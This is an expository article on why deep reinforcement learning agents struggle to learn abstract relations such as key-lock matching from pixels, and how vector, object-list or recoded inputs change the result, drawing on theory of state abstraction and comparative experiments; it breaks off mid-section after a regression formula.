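# Why Deep Reinforcement Learning Struggles to Learn Abstract Relations from Pixels, and What the Choice of State Representation Changes

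## How an agent learns from images, and what else it can be given

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent uses a neural network, and since 2013 that network has often taken its input directly from the screen of a video game. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that until 2013, games researchers widely thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate to be useful.

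An agent can receive the same game as an image, a few coordinates, a list of objects, or the output of a vision network trained earlier for another purpose. The choice seems to matter most in tasks that depend on an abstract relation, such as whether a key matches a lock. Agents that learn from images alone often fail at these tasks, or score well without learning the relation, where agents with a better-suited input succeed. There are also cases where the reverse is true.

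### States, actions, rewards and observations

The usual formal model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the immediate reward, a single number. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

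A state is a description of the situation that, together with the agent's action, determines what can happen next. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, the state must include everything about the past that makes a difference for the future. In a game with a locked door, for example, the state has to record whether the agent is carrying the key.

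The agent's policy, π, assigns a probability to each action in each state. The agent is trained to get a high return, which is the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state if the agent follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and then follows its policy. The agent relies mostly on values because rewards tend to come late. A step towards the key gives no reward, but it leads to a state of higher value.

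The agent usually receives an observation instead of the state itself. An observation function maps each state to an observation. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* already includes this idea as an "input function". The function can lose information. For example, one frame of a ball game shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so many different states produce the same picture.

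One decision process can also have any number of observation functions. Repainting the walls of a maze changes the pixels but leaves the maze's layout, moves and rewards the same. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) fixes the dynamics of one process and varies only the observations, to study agents that tie reward to irrelevant features of what they observe. Different inputs can be compared fairly in the same way, by keeping S, A, P, R and γ fixed and changing only the observation function.

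Textbooks mostly don't discuss how to choose a state representation. In *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Sutton and Barto assume that a preprocessing system supplies the state signal, and they focus on what to do with it. They later note that the representation of states can strongly affect performance, and that such choices are "at present more art than science."

### Inside a pixel agent

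A pixel agent takes only images as input and trains its whole network from reward. Most pixel agents are modelled on the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind presented in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). DQN outplayed a human expert on three of the seven Atari games they tried.

The game produces colour frames of 210 × 160 pixels. The program converts each frame to greyscale, shrinks and crops it to 84 × 84, and stacks the last four frames, which gives the network 28,224 numbers as input. Stacking is a simple way to capture motion, since a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is going.

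The image then passes through two convolutional layers. A convolutional filter is a small window of weights that slides across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, using the same weights everywhere. The first layer has 16 filters of 8 × 8 pixels that move four pixels at a time, and the second has 32 filters of 4 × 4 that move two at a time over the first layer's output. The output is 32 maps of 9 × 9 numbers. Each of those numbers depends on a patch of 20 × 20 pixels, roughly a quarter as wide as the screen.

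A dense layer of 256 units follows, and each unit takes a weighted sum of all 2,592 numbers. The output layer has one unit for each available action, between 4 and 18 in total, and each unit estimates Q for its action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes moves at random to keep exploring.

*Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) describes a convolutional layer as relating only neighbouring elements and reusing one rule across the whole image, whereas a dense layer relates all elements to each other without any reuse. The dense layer holds about 664,000 of the roughly 680,000 weights in the 2013 network. So the network compares things that are far apart on the screen in the layer that has the most weights to learn and shares none of them between positions.

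A larger 2015 version used three convolutional layers and exceeded human-level play on 29 of 49 games, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). It also has a dense layer of 512 units and is the standard Atari network that Bista (2026) describes in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Researchers call the convolutional part the encoder because it turns an observation into internal features. The layers after it make the decision. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) use this division in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* to separate two sources of an agent's shortfall. Recognition regret is the gap in performance between the best possible agent and the best agent limited to this encoder's features. Decision regret is the additional loss from the actual decision layers.

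In one worked example, an agent plays a game with three states and sees each state as a noisy picture of a digit. The best agent earns a discounted total of 4.263. If the encoder guesses the digit at random one time in ten, even the best decision layers can earn only 3.992. If the decision layers also act at random one time in ten, the total drops to 3.680. The two losses are harder to tell apart in a real pixel agent because the encoder and decision layers learn together.

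These agents also learn from the same limited signal, the reward. An image classifier gets a correct label with every training picture, but an agent's reward can arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it. Mnih and colleagues gave their network the video, the reward, a signal for the end of the game and the set of legal actions, but nothing about the emulator's internal state. Two algorithms for updating a network's weights from rewards appear often in this literature.

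DQN is a value-based method, so it learns Q and derives its policy from it. It trains on steps drawn at random from a large memory of past play, so that one stretch of the game does not dominate the updates. For each step, it computes a target, the reward plus γ times the highest Q-estimate at the next observation, and adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between its estimate and that target. The 2015 version computes the target with a frozen copy of the network that it refreshes periodically.

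Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is policy-based, meaning its network outputs action probabilities directly, alongside an estimate of the state's value. After each batch of play, PPO raises the probability of actions that did better than the value estimate and lowers the probability of those that did worse. It clips the objective so that there is no gain from moving a probability outside a set range in one update, usually 0.8 to 1.2 times its old value. On seven simulated robot tasks, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports an average score of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, on a scale where random play scores 0.

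In both cases, training propagates the error back through every layer to the first filters. The encoder learns to pick out keys only if doing so reduces that error.

### One small game in four forms

In one example game, a wall with a locked blue door splits a room of eight by eight tiles. The agent, a blue key and a red key are on one side, and a green goal square is on the other. The layout and rewards follow Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, a task in the MiniGrid collection of small test games. The agent can turn, step forward, pick things up and open doors. It receives a single reward at the end of each episode. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) for success and 0 for failure.

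The second key and the matching rule come from Box-World, a game that Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018) built for *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In Box-World, a key opens only the lock of its own colour, and the key the agent holds appears in the top-left corner of the picture. If the picture didn't show this key, states that differ only in what the agent is carrying would look the same.

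The table shows one moment of this game, with columns and rows counted from zero at the top left.

| Input | What the agent receives | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | A colour picture of the room, 8 pixels to a tile | 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers |
| State vector | 2, 5, 3, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 0, 4, 3, 2, 2, 6, 6, 0 | 16 numbers |
| Object list | agent (2, 5, facing up); key (blue, 1, 2); key (red, 3, 4); door (blue, 4, 3, locked); goal (6, 6) | 5 entries |
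| Pretrained features | The output of an encoder that learned earlier, from other images or another objective, when it receives the picture | Hundreds or thousands of numbers, depending on the encoder |

The state vector and the object list contain the same facts. In the vector, a number's position determines its meaning. The first three numbers are the agent's column, row and heading, the next three are the first key's column, row and colour, and so on through the second key, the door, the goal and the agent's hand. Adding a third key would require new positions in the vector but only another entry in the object list, provided the network can take in a list of varying length. In games where things move by themselves, each entry in the list also includes a velocity.

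Pretrained features differ from the pixel agent's own features only in when and how they were learned. Echchahed and Castro distinguish representations that a network learns before reinforcement learning begins from those it learns alongside the policy. If the designer freezes a pretrained encoder, reward trains only the decision layers. Whether the encoder's output still records where each key is depends on what information its pretraining led it to keep.

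MiniGrid's default observation is called "image" and has the shape of one, 7 × 7 × 3, but the three numbers for each tile are codes for object type, colour and door state. A locked blue door, for example, is (4, 2, 2). *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives* (2019) notes that these arrays are not colour pictures and gives faster training as one benefit of using them. Here they count as symbolic input because they consist of discrete, named elements. To get pixels, a researcher has to switch on one of the converters listed in the Farama Foundation's *Action Bonus* documentation. Other converters in that list provide the whole grid in code, a flat vector, or triples of column, row and object number, so a MiniGrid result is hard to interpret without knowing which observation the agent received.

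### What makes a relation abstract

Battaglia and colleagues define an entity as an element with attributes, such as an object with a size and a mass, and a relation as a property between entities, such as "same size as" or "heavier than". A relation is abstract if it holds regardless of what the entities look like. Three abstract relations recur in the experiments on this subject.

The simplest abstract relation is whether two shapes are the same or different. An agent that has learned it can compare shapes it has never seen. Relative position, such as "left of", is another. Zambaldi and colleagues point out that a ball can be left of a square whether a centimetre or a kilometre separates them, which makes the relation hard to detect with a filter whose window has a fixed width.

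Box-World places keys and boxes at random in each level, so memorising positions doesn't help an agent, but the rule unlocks(key, lock) carries over from one level to the next. To check whether an agent had learned this rule or only stored particular pairs, Zambaldi and colleagues ran a zero-shot test, which is a test on a changed task with no further training. They used key and lock combinations that had never been needed to reach the goal in training. They also noticed that matching is easy in their coloured version, because a key and its lock have identical pixel values and the agent only has to check whether the colours are the same. So they examined a second version with arbitrary codes, in which nothing about a key resembles its lock.

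In the small grid game, the first move depends on whether the key's colour matches the door's. With the state vector, the network has to learn that the sixth number should equal the twelfth, and that the ninth does not. With the object list, it has to compare each key's colour entry with the door's. With pixels, it has to find two small patches of colour, whose positions change between episodes, and compare them across a distance too long for any filter in the 2013 network to span. All three inputs contain the answer, but that does not make it easy to use.

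The experiments that follow test whether the form of the input determines whether an agent learns a relation like this. The image contains all the information needed, so a large enough network could in principle learn the comparison with enough play. The pixel agent may still fail, because it has to learn what a key looks like, where the keys are and that colours must match, all from a single number at the end of each episode. The agent given the object list only has to learn that colours must match.

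## When an input contains a relation and when it makes the relation easy to use

Suppose that some function f computes the symbolic input z from the image x, so that z = f(x), and that the pixel agent may use any policy. For every policy π that acts on the symbols, the pixel agent can then compute f(x), apply π and take the same actions. The best pixel policy therefore gets at least as much reward as the best symbolic policy.

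The counterpart in information theory is the data processing inequality. Mutual information, I(X; Y), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. If x is the image and a* is the right action, then I(f(x); a*) ≤ I(x; a*) for any function f, so no computation on the image can add information about what to do.

Both results concern the best policy that exists. They don't establish how much play an agent needs to find it, and f may be as hard to learn as a good object detector. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates the difference with intercepted messages. Encrypted messages carry a lot of information about an opponent's plans in the standard sense, but someone who can't decrypt them learns nothing about those plans.

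The paper therefore measures information relative to a set V of predictors that the learner can use. Usable information is I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X). H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average prediction loss, in bits, that any predictor in V reaches with X as its input, and H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without X. Decryption creates usable information, so the data processing inequality does not hold for this measure. *Data Checklist* (2024) treats the inequality as intact because a computed feature only makes existing information more usable. The two papers differ only in which quantity they call information.

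### Where the premise fails

The argument fails if no function f exists, as when the state vector includes velocities and the image is a single frame. DQN stacks frames for this reason, but stacking does not help with variables that never appear on screen. For example, a researcher can read a countdown to the next enemy from a game's memory and give it to the agent. No policy on images can match an agent that knows the countdown exactly. An experiment that compares the two agents then measures the effect of missing information together with the difficulty of using the information in the images.

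An object list can also omit something the agent needs, such as the walls. The list is still a function of the image, so the best policy using pixels is strictly better than the best policy using the list.

*Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) defines a block Markov decision process, in which each observation is enough to identify the hidden state. A hidden state s generates an observation x with probability q(x | s), and no observation can come from two different states. The observations therefore split into blocks, one per state, and a perfect decoder f* exists with f*(x) = s. Without the block condition, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent may have to remember earlier observations to work out which state it is in. The condition is strict, but according to the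 paper, learning cannot be efficient without it if the reward may depend on the hidden state in any way.

### Grouping states that the agent may treat alike

An agent has to do more than decode the state, because most of the state may not matter. *On the necessity of abstraction* (Konidaris, 2019) uses chess to make this point. AlphaZero mastered the game in about four hours of self-play. Its input was an 8 × 8 array in which each square is empty or holds one of six piece types in one of two colours, and its actions were the legal moves. A robot with a camera and motorised joints receives neither the array nor the list of moves. It gets high-resolution pictures that change with the lighting, the angle and the style of the pieces, even when the position on the board is the same.

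Konidaris argues that a general agent needs rich senses because it faces many tasks, but that it can feasibly solve each task only in a compact form suited to it. The agent therefore has to build that form itself. The argument rests on examples rather than a proof, and agents that learned Atari games from raw pixels look like counterexamples. Konidaris replies that a deep network's layers transform the input before the policy uses it, so these agents probably succeed partly by learning an abstraction. That may well be right, but if any network that succeeds counts as having abstracted, the claim is hard to refute.

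A state abstraction is a function φ from the set of states S to a smaller set S̄. The agent treats s₁ and s₂ alike whenever φ(s₁) = φ(s₂). Definitions differ in what the grouping must preserve. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* lists five that Li, Walsh and Littman set out in 2006. The strictest preserves the rewards and transitions of every action, while the loosest preserves only the best action.

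The strictest is bisimulation. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) also gives its other name, model-irrelevance abstraction. It allows φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) only if, for every action a and every group of states G,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a),

where P(G | s, a) is the sum of P(s′ | s, a) over all states s′ in G. The two states must pay the same and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities.

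In the small game with a locked door and two keys, suppose the designer picks from six colours and the first key is the one that fits. The door and its key share one of the six colours and the other key has one of the remaining five, which gives 30 colourings of the same layout. Every action has the same reward and the same effect in all 30, so a bisimulation can put them in one group. Grouping them discards everything about colour except which key matches the door, which is the abstract relation in this game.

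An MDP homomorphism also allows the actions to change names. It consists of a map φ on states and, for each state s, a map g_s from the actions there to the actions of a smaller process with reward R̄ and transitions P̄, such that

R̄(φ(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a) and P̄(G | φ(s), g_s(a)) = P(G | s, a).

A room and its top-to-bottom reflection are the same problem, with left and right turns swapped. A bisimulation generally can't merge them because it compares each action only with the same action in the other room. A homomorphism can, because its state-dependent action mapping g_s can match a left turn in one room with a right turn in the other.

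These definitions describe a good grouping but do not give a practical way to find one. Konidaris notes that the minimisation problem behind bisimulation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time.

### Two objects on a grid

Recording the relation between two objects instead of their exact positions can reduce the number of distinct cases. Two different objects can occupy separate tiles of an 8 × 8 grid in 64 × 63 = 4,032 ways. The offset from the first object to the second, in columns and rows, has only 15 × 15 − 1 = 224 possible values, since each part runs from −7 to 7 and (0, 0) is excluded. Each offset covers 18 placements on average, but "one column to the right, same row" covers 56 and "seven right, seven down" covers only one.

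If the task depends only on whether the first object is to the left of the second, three cases are enough. The first object is to the left in 1,792 placements and to the right in another 1,792, and the two objects share a column in 448.

Grouping states by offset preserves the best action and its value, but it is not quite a bisimulation. Suppose the first object is an agent that has to walk to the second. A step away from the target changes the offset in the middle of the grid but not against a wall, so the same action can have different effects in two placements with the same offset. The distance to the target and the best moves still depend only on the offset, because a shortest path never runs into the outer wall. The grouping therefore meets one of the looser definitions of state abstraction, which is enough for an agent to act well.

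Given coordinates, a network can compute the offset between two objects with one subtraction per axis, and a single linear unit can decide "left of" by checking the sign of x₂ − x₁. With pixels, the network first has to find both objects.

### Same colour and different colour

Same/different is harder, even for an agent that already has symbols. A common code for colour is the one-hot vector, which has one position per colour, with a 1 at the object's colour and 0 elsewhere. When the first object has colour i and the second has colour j, a linear function of their two vectors gives the score wᵢ + w′ⱼ + b, where w and w′ contain one weight per colour for each object and b is a constant. Suppose that this score is above zero for every matching pair and for no other pair.

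Red–red and blue–blue both match, so their scores have a positive sum:

(w_red + w′_red + b) + (w_blue + w′_blue + b) > 0.

Red–blue and blue–red don't match, so theirs do not:

(w_red + w′_blue + b) + (w_blue + w′_red + b) ≤ 0.

The two sums contain the same terms, so they are equal. This is a contradiction, so no linear function computes same/different. The proof also rules out any score that adds a function of the first object alone to a function of the second alone. It still holds if each colour is a single number, as in the state vector of the small game.

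When there are two colours and all four pairs are equally likely, a pair carries one bit of information about whether its colours match. A linear predictor can use none of that information, so it can do no better than guess. If the input also includes the product uᵀv, where u and v are the one-hot vectors of the two colours, a linear predictor can use the whole bit, because the product is 1 when the colours match and 0 when they don't.

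A network with a hidden layer can compute the product itself. One hidden unit per colour is enough, each with output max(0, uᵢ + vᵢ − 1), which is 1 only if both objects have colour i. But these units are separate detectors for red–red, blue–blue and so on, so learning them doesn't help the network recognise a match in a new colour.

Let i and j be two colours that never occur in training. Their input positions are always 0, so the error never updates the weights attached to them, and those weights keep their random starting values. If w and w′ are a hidden unit's weights for the first and second colour in a pair, the unit receives wᵢ + w′ᵢ from the matching pair (i, i) and wᵢ + w′ⱼ from the non-matching pair (i, j). If the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, these two sums have the same distribution, and so do the outputs computed from them. Averaged over random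 starts, the network is therefore equally likely to answer "same" for either pair. If half the test pairs match, its average accuracy is 50 per cent, however well it did in training.

The product uᵀv works for new colours because it treats all colours alike and has no weights to learn. An object list supplies the things to compare, but the network still has to make the comparison. Whether the network learns a comparison that works for all colours depends on how the colours are encoded and on the architecture.

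### Learning in terms of hidden states

The counts above suggest that learning should cost less when the agent works with fewer states. For block Markov decision processes, Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove a result of this kind. Their agent never receives the hidden state, and it learns a decoder one time step at a time:

1. It visits the states it has already identified at the previous step, takes random actions and records the observations that follow.
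2. It fits a regression that predicts, from each new observation, which earlier state and action led to it. The ideal prediction is identical for all observations that come from one hidden state.
3. It clusters the predictions and treats each cluster as a hidden state.
4. It works out how to reach each new state, then moves on to the next time step.

The method can distinguish two hidden states only if they don't arise from the same earlier states and actions in the same proportions. Otherwise, its predictions for the two states are the same and the clustering merges them. This separability condition always holds when actions have deterministic outcomes, because the same state and action then always lead to the same next state.

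In that deterministic case, the number of episodes grows as M²K²H log|𝒢|, apart from constants and smaller factors. M is the largest number of hidden states at any step, K the number of actions, H the length of an episode and |𝒢| the number of candidate functions for the regression. The number of episodes does not depend on the number of possible images. The difficulty of interpreting images affects it only through log|𝒢|, which grows with the number of candidate functions the designer has to allow. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a good decoder reduces the problem to an ordinary one with a small table of states. It also describes HOMER, a later algorithm by Misra and colleagues whose resource requirements are polynomial in the number of hidden states, the number of actions, the episode length and the inverse of the permitted error.

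An experiment by Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues separates having the state from knowing how to explore. The task is a combination lock with three states and four actions at each of H steps. From either of the two good states, two actions lead on to a good state at the next step, and the other two lead to the third state, which has no reward and no way back. The decoding agent received the hidden state mixed with noise, in one version as three informative bits followed by H random ones. With H = 50, that version has more than 10¹⁵ possible observations at each step.

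For comparison, ordinary Q-learning received the hidden state itself and explored by sometimes acting at random. It could not solve any lock of 15 or more steps within 100,000 episodes. Only one random action sequence in 2¹⁵ = 32,768 reaches a rewarding end, so random exploration would succeed about three times in 100,000 episodes. The decoding agent did exponentially better despite its worse input. An agent that explores systematically but has to infer the state can therefore outperform one that is given the state. However, the noisy bits are much easier to decode than a picture, because a linear function is enough to decode them.

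The M² in the bound is a problem for relational tasks. A decoder that recovers the exact state of the two-object grid still leaves 4,032 states, so M² is about 16 million, whereas with the 224 offsets it would be about 50,000. Block-MDP theory removes the need for extra samples when each state has many images, but not when each relation has many states.

### Good features and slow learning

Several results show that a good representation does not guarantee efficient learning. *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (Amortila, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows that many standard classes of problems are easy when the agent receives the hidden state but not when it has to decode that state.

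The hard case is a matching task. There are N binary trees with N leaves each. The agent starts at the root of a random tree and earns a reward only if it reaches the leaf whose number equals the tree's number. The rules are known in advance, so an agent that receives the true numbers has nothing to learn. If the tree numbers are instead shifted by a fixed, unknown amount, the agent has to learn which of N possible shifts was used. Ordinary supervised learning could do this with on the order of log N labelled examples, but the agent needs at least on the order of N / log N episodes, because reaching a wrong leaf gives it almost no information about the shift.

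The paper also proves that learning remains possible when the hidden states fit in a small table, in line with the block-MDP guarantees, or when one fixed distribution over states covers every possible transition reasonably well. It leaves open whether bisimulation structure is enough. The difficulty also eases if the agent is told the true states after each training episode. Learning to decode states then becomes ordinary classification, and the agent's shortfall is at most that of an agent with the true states plus a term for decoding errors.

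Computation can be an obstacle too. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) constructs block Markov decision processes in which exploring takes provably more computation than the corresponding regression problem, so even an agent given a solver for the regression cannot find a good policy efficiently.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, give the agent features from which a linear function predicts the Q-values of every policy with a small error, of order √(H/d) for d features and H steps. Some tasks still require a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H, even if the agent knows every transition and only the reward is unknown. The same holds if a linear function of the features gives the best action perfectly and with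 a clear margin. They attribute this to a mismatch of distributions. The fit would be easy with a fixed set of data, but the agent doesn't know in advance which states it should fit well, because they depend on the policy it has yet to find.

It matters whether the features are exact. If outcomes are deterministic and a linear function of the features gives the optimal Q-values exactly, earlier work shows that a polynomial number of episodes is enough. When outcomes are random, exact features don't always help. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020) proves that learning can take exponentially many samples even with exact linear features, when the number of actions is also exponential. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) extends this to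 tasks where the best action is better than the rest by a fixed amount, if the agent can only learn by playing and cannot jump to any state it chooses.

All of these results are worst cases, and some are far from the conditions in games. In the construction by Wang and colleagues, there are about e^(d/288) actions, and the agent learns almost nothing until it finds the one good action. With the 18 actions of an Atari console, it could try them all. The bounds from Du, Kakade and colleagues are harder to dismiss because they hold for a small, fixed number of actions, and almost every feature extractor has a hard task of this kind. They show that hard tasks exist for a given set of features, but not that these include the tasks people care about.

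### Lights Out and the value of recoding

A new representation can also make learning much faster without adding any information. Park, Mann and Levine (2025) test this in *Dual Goal Representations* with Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button switches that button and its neighbours on or off. The agent has to turn one pattern of lights into another. The boards have 4 × 5 or 4 × 6 buttons, so the smaller has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible patterns.

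Both agents used a version of DQN that takes the goal as an additional input, and both learned from the same fixed data, 40,000 sequences of 25 random presses. One agent received the lights as they are. The other received the current board and the goal each as a list of 64 numbers, the fewest presses needed to reach that board from each of 64 random patterns. The full list of distances from all patterns identifies a board uniquely, so recoding a board as that list loses no information. The agent given distances learned substantially faster and reached the goals more often.

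The rules of the puzzle probably explain why. Pressing a button twice undoes it and the order of presses doesn't matter, so a solution is just a set of buttons. With the raw lights, whether a button belongs to the set depends on whether an odd or even number of certain lights differ between board and goal. This is the same/different problem with many inputs instead of two. Every board has its own set of presses that produces it from a blank board, and the distance between two boards is the number of buttons that are in one board's set but not the other's. With enough distances, a weighted sum of them gives the set for any board. The network then only has to compare the board's set with the goal's, button by button, which is a much smaller calculation.

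However, the distances came from an exhaustive search of the puzzle, so the agent did not have to do the computation that makes the puzzle hard. Park and colleagues say that the distances are privileged information and that the experiment shows what an ideal representation could do.

They also tested a version without this help, in which a network estimates the distances from data. On 13 simulated robot tasks with state vectors as input, this version raised the average score from 34 to 41 out of 100 with one learning algorithm, from 33 to 39 with another and from 20 to 23 with a third. With the first algorithm, however, the score on a task in which a four-legged robot dribbles a ball fell from 47 to 31. On two puzzles with image input, no learned goal representation scored above zero.

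### Fewer abstract states and larger tasks

So far, the benefit of grouping states has been more efficient learning. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) connects grouping to a different goal, training an agent on small versions of a task so that it can solve larger ones without further training.

Their setting is a POMDP with infinitely many hidden states and a finite number of observations and actions. The agent's abstraction φ maps its whole history of observations and actions to one of n abstract states. Training and testing use the same rules but different sets of starting points, which may not overlap. For example, the agent might train only from starting points within three steps of the goal, then be tested from 50 steps away.

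The main theorem bounds the loss, the difference in test return between the best policy and the policy that is best in the abstract training task:

loss ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × Σ [ e_R + (γ/2)·V_max·e_P + d_R + (γ/2)·V_max·d_P ].

The errors e_R and e_P measure how far the abstract model's rewards and transitions are from the real ones, because φ has merged histories that differ. The terms d_R and d_P measure how far the abstract training task differs from the abstract test task. V_max is the highest possible value of a state. The sum has one part for the best policy and one for the abstract policy, and each part weights errors by how often that policy visits a state in the test task. This weighting is the main technical novelty. Older definitions require a small error in every state, which forces the agent to distinguish many states, while here large errors in rarely visited states add little to the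 sum.

A corollary brings in the number of abstract states. It assumes that the agent trains for T steps, that its model is accurate to within ε for every abstract state it has visited, and that its predictions for the others are arbitrary. It also assumes that the shares of time spent in each abstract state, in training and in testing, are random draws in which every division is equally likely. The bound then has the order of

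1/n^|A| + (1 − u)·ε + u + B, where u = (n − 1)/(T + n − 1).

|A| is the number of actions, and B covers differences between the two tasks that no abstraction of this kind removes. The quantity u can be read as the expected share of test time that the agent spends in abstract states it never met in training. For T = 1,000, it is about 80 per cent with the 4,032 placements of the two-object grid, 18 per cent with the 224 offsets and 0.2 per cent with the three cases of "left of".

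As n grows, the first term falls and u rises, so the loss is lowest at some intermediate size. The formula is a rough guide, because it depends only on the number of abstract states, and two abstractions of equal size can differ completely in whether they merge the right histories. The assumption about random shares is for convenience, and there is no reason to expect real tasks to satisfy it.

Mustakim and Lehnert illustrate the trade-off with a game of "warm and cold" on an endless grid. The agent doesn't observe its position, only whether its last step brought it closer to the goal. Its abstract state is the last k steps of actions and observations. They computed the policy by listing every history that can occur from starting points within three steps of the goal and recording which action was best after each. They then tested it from 50 steps away. Memories of one or two steps led to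 many mistakes because they don't establish the direction of the goal. Four steps worked well. Longer memories led to more mistakes again, because many test histories had never occurred in training and the policy chose at random.

In the second experiment, the agent stands in a corridor and first sees an arrow pointing towards the goal, then sees nothing until it arrives. Three abstract states are enough, one for each arrow and one for the goal, and with them a policy learned in short corridors works at any length. A policy that depends on the full history soon falls to random choice in longer corridors. The starts used in training also matter, because an agent that sees the arrow for only one direction can't learn the other arrow's meaning from any abstraction.

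Both experiments use lookup tables, which cannot generalise to unfamiliar entries. A neural network can interpolate, so having too many abstract states may do less harm in practice. The abstractions were chosen by hand, and designing an algorithm to learn them is left to future work. The inputs were already symbols (warm or cold, left or right), which an agent that sees only pixels would first have to learn to recognise.

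## How much changes when only the input changes

Measuring the representation gap requires a single task with several observation functions. Most benchmarks don't offer that, because games with more complicated pictures usually have more complicated rules too. A few research groups have built such tasks, and their results differ. Images hinder the agent a lot in some games and little in others, and in some cases the agent learns faster from images.

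Even these experiments seldom change the input alone. An image normally goes through a convolutional encoder and a vector through dense layers, so the two agents also differ in their networks. The gap in their performance therefore reflects both the input and the layers that process it.

### The same game as an image and as a vector

Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, compared the two inputs in four kinds of game, using their own software library, Pharos. In the simple grid, the agent walks to a goal square, and in frozen lake it also has to avoid holes. These games have fewer than 100 states. In freeway, the agent crosses a road full of moving cars, and in breakout it bounces a ball off a paddle to clear bricks. These two have millions of states.

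For each game they made variants with different grid sizes, numbers of cars or paddle widths. Some variants also added randomness by sometimes replacing the agent's action or repeating its last one. They trained DQN on every variant with two kinds of input, an image and a vector that describes the state completely. The image agent had a convolutional encoder and the vector agent had a fully connected one, but nothing else differed. Training lasted 50,000 steps in the small games and 600,000 in the large ones, and they averaged the results over five runs.

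The table shows average scores on some of the variants without added randomness, including scores from a repeat of the experiment with PPO. It lists two versions of each simple grid, which probably differ in their penalties.

| Variant | DQN, image | DQN, vector | PPO, image | PPO, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple grid, 8 × 8, first version | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Simple grid, 8 × 8, second version | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
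| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Freeway, 20 cars, lane length 11, slow player | 0.12 | −0.60 | −2.77 | 0.01 |
| Breakout, 12 × 10 | 49.84 | 34.43 | 11.89 | 3.50 |
| Breakout, 24 × 8 | 35.00 | 20.67 | 2.67 | 2.03 |

DQN does better with vector input in the small games and with image input in the large ones. The image agent scored higher in 26 of the 30 freeway variants and 25 of the 30 breakout variants. The most lopsided result was in frozen lake, where the image agent learned nothing useful in 50,000 steps even though the 4 × 4 grid has only 16 squares.

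Conserva and colleagues argue that their findings don't depend on the algorithm, because the performance of PPO and DQN correlates at 0.81. That correlation may mostly reflect how much higher scores are in breakout than in the other games. In freeway, PPO did better with the vector in 23 of the 30 variants, whereas DQN mostly did better with the image. In breakout, PPO still did better with the image in 19 of 30, though many of the differences are smaller than the spread between runs. So the advantage of images in freeway seems to depend more on DQN than on the game.

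They tentatively attribute the reversal to neural networks' tendency to learn smooth functions, in which similar inputs produce similar outputs, because such functions fit table-like data poorly. They also say that no available tool can identify the cause. In a small grid the vector is a pair of coordinates, but in freeway and breakout it has to describe many cars or bricks, so it becomes a long row of numbers in which changing a single entry by one can turn a safe step into a collision.

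Weight sharing could also explain it. A convolutional filter that learns to detect a car next to the agent works in every lane, while a dense network has to learn about each car's entries separately. But under both explanations, images should give better results in freeway with any algorithm, and PPO's results don't fit that.

### Whether the structure of a game predicts its difficulty

The main purpose of Pharos was to test whether measures of difficulty from the theory of small, tabular problems carry over to deep networks. Conserva and colleagues measured difficulty as cumulative regret, the reward that the agent missed compared with the best policy, summed over training. They used three measures to predict it:

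- The diameter is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to travel between, under the policy that makes the trip fastest.
- The suboptimality gap of an action is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), the return the agent loses by taking that action once and playing perfectly afterwards. Small gaps make the best action hard to identify.
- The effective horizon is, roughly, how far ahead an agent has to look to choose well.

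They fitted a linear model of the form

regret ≈ α + β₁·(image or vector) + (a constant for each game) + β₂·log(effective horizon) + β₃·log(gaps) + β₄·log(diameter).

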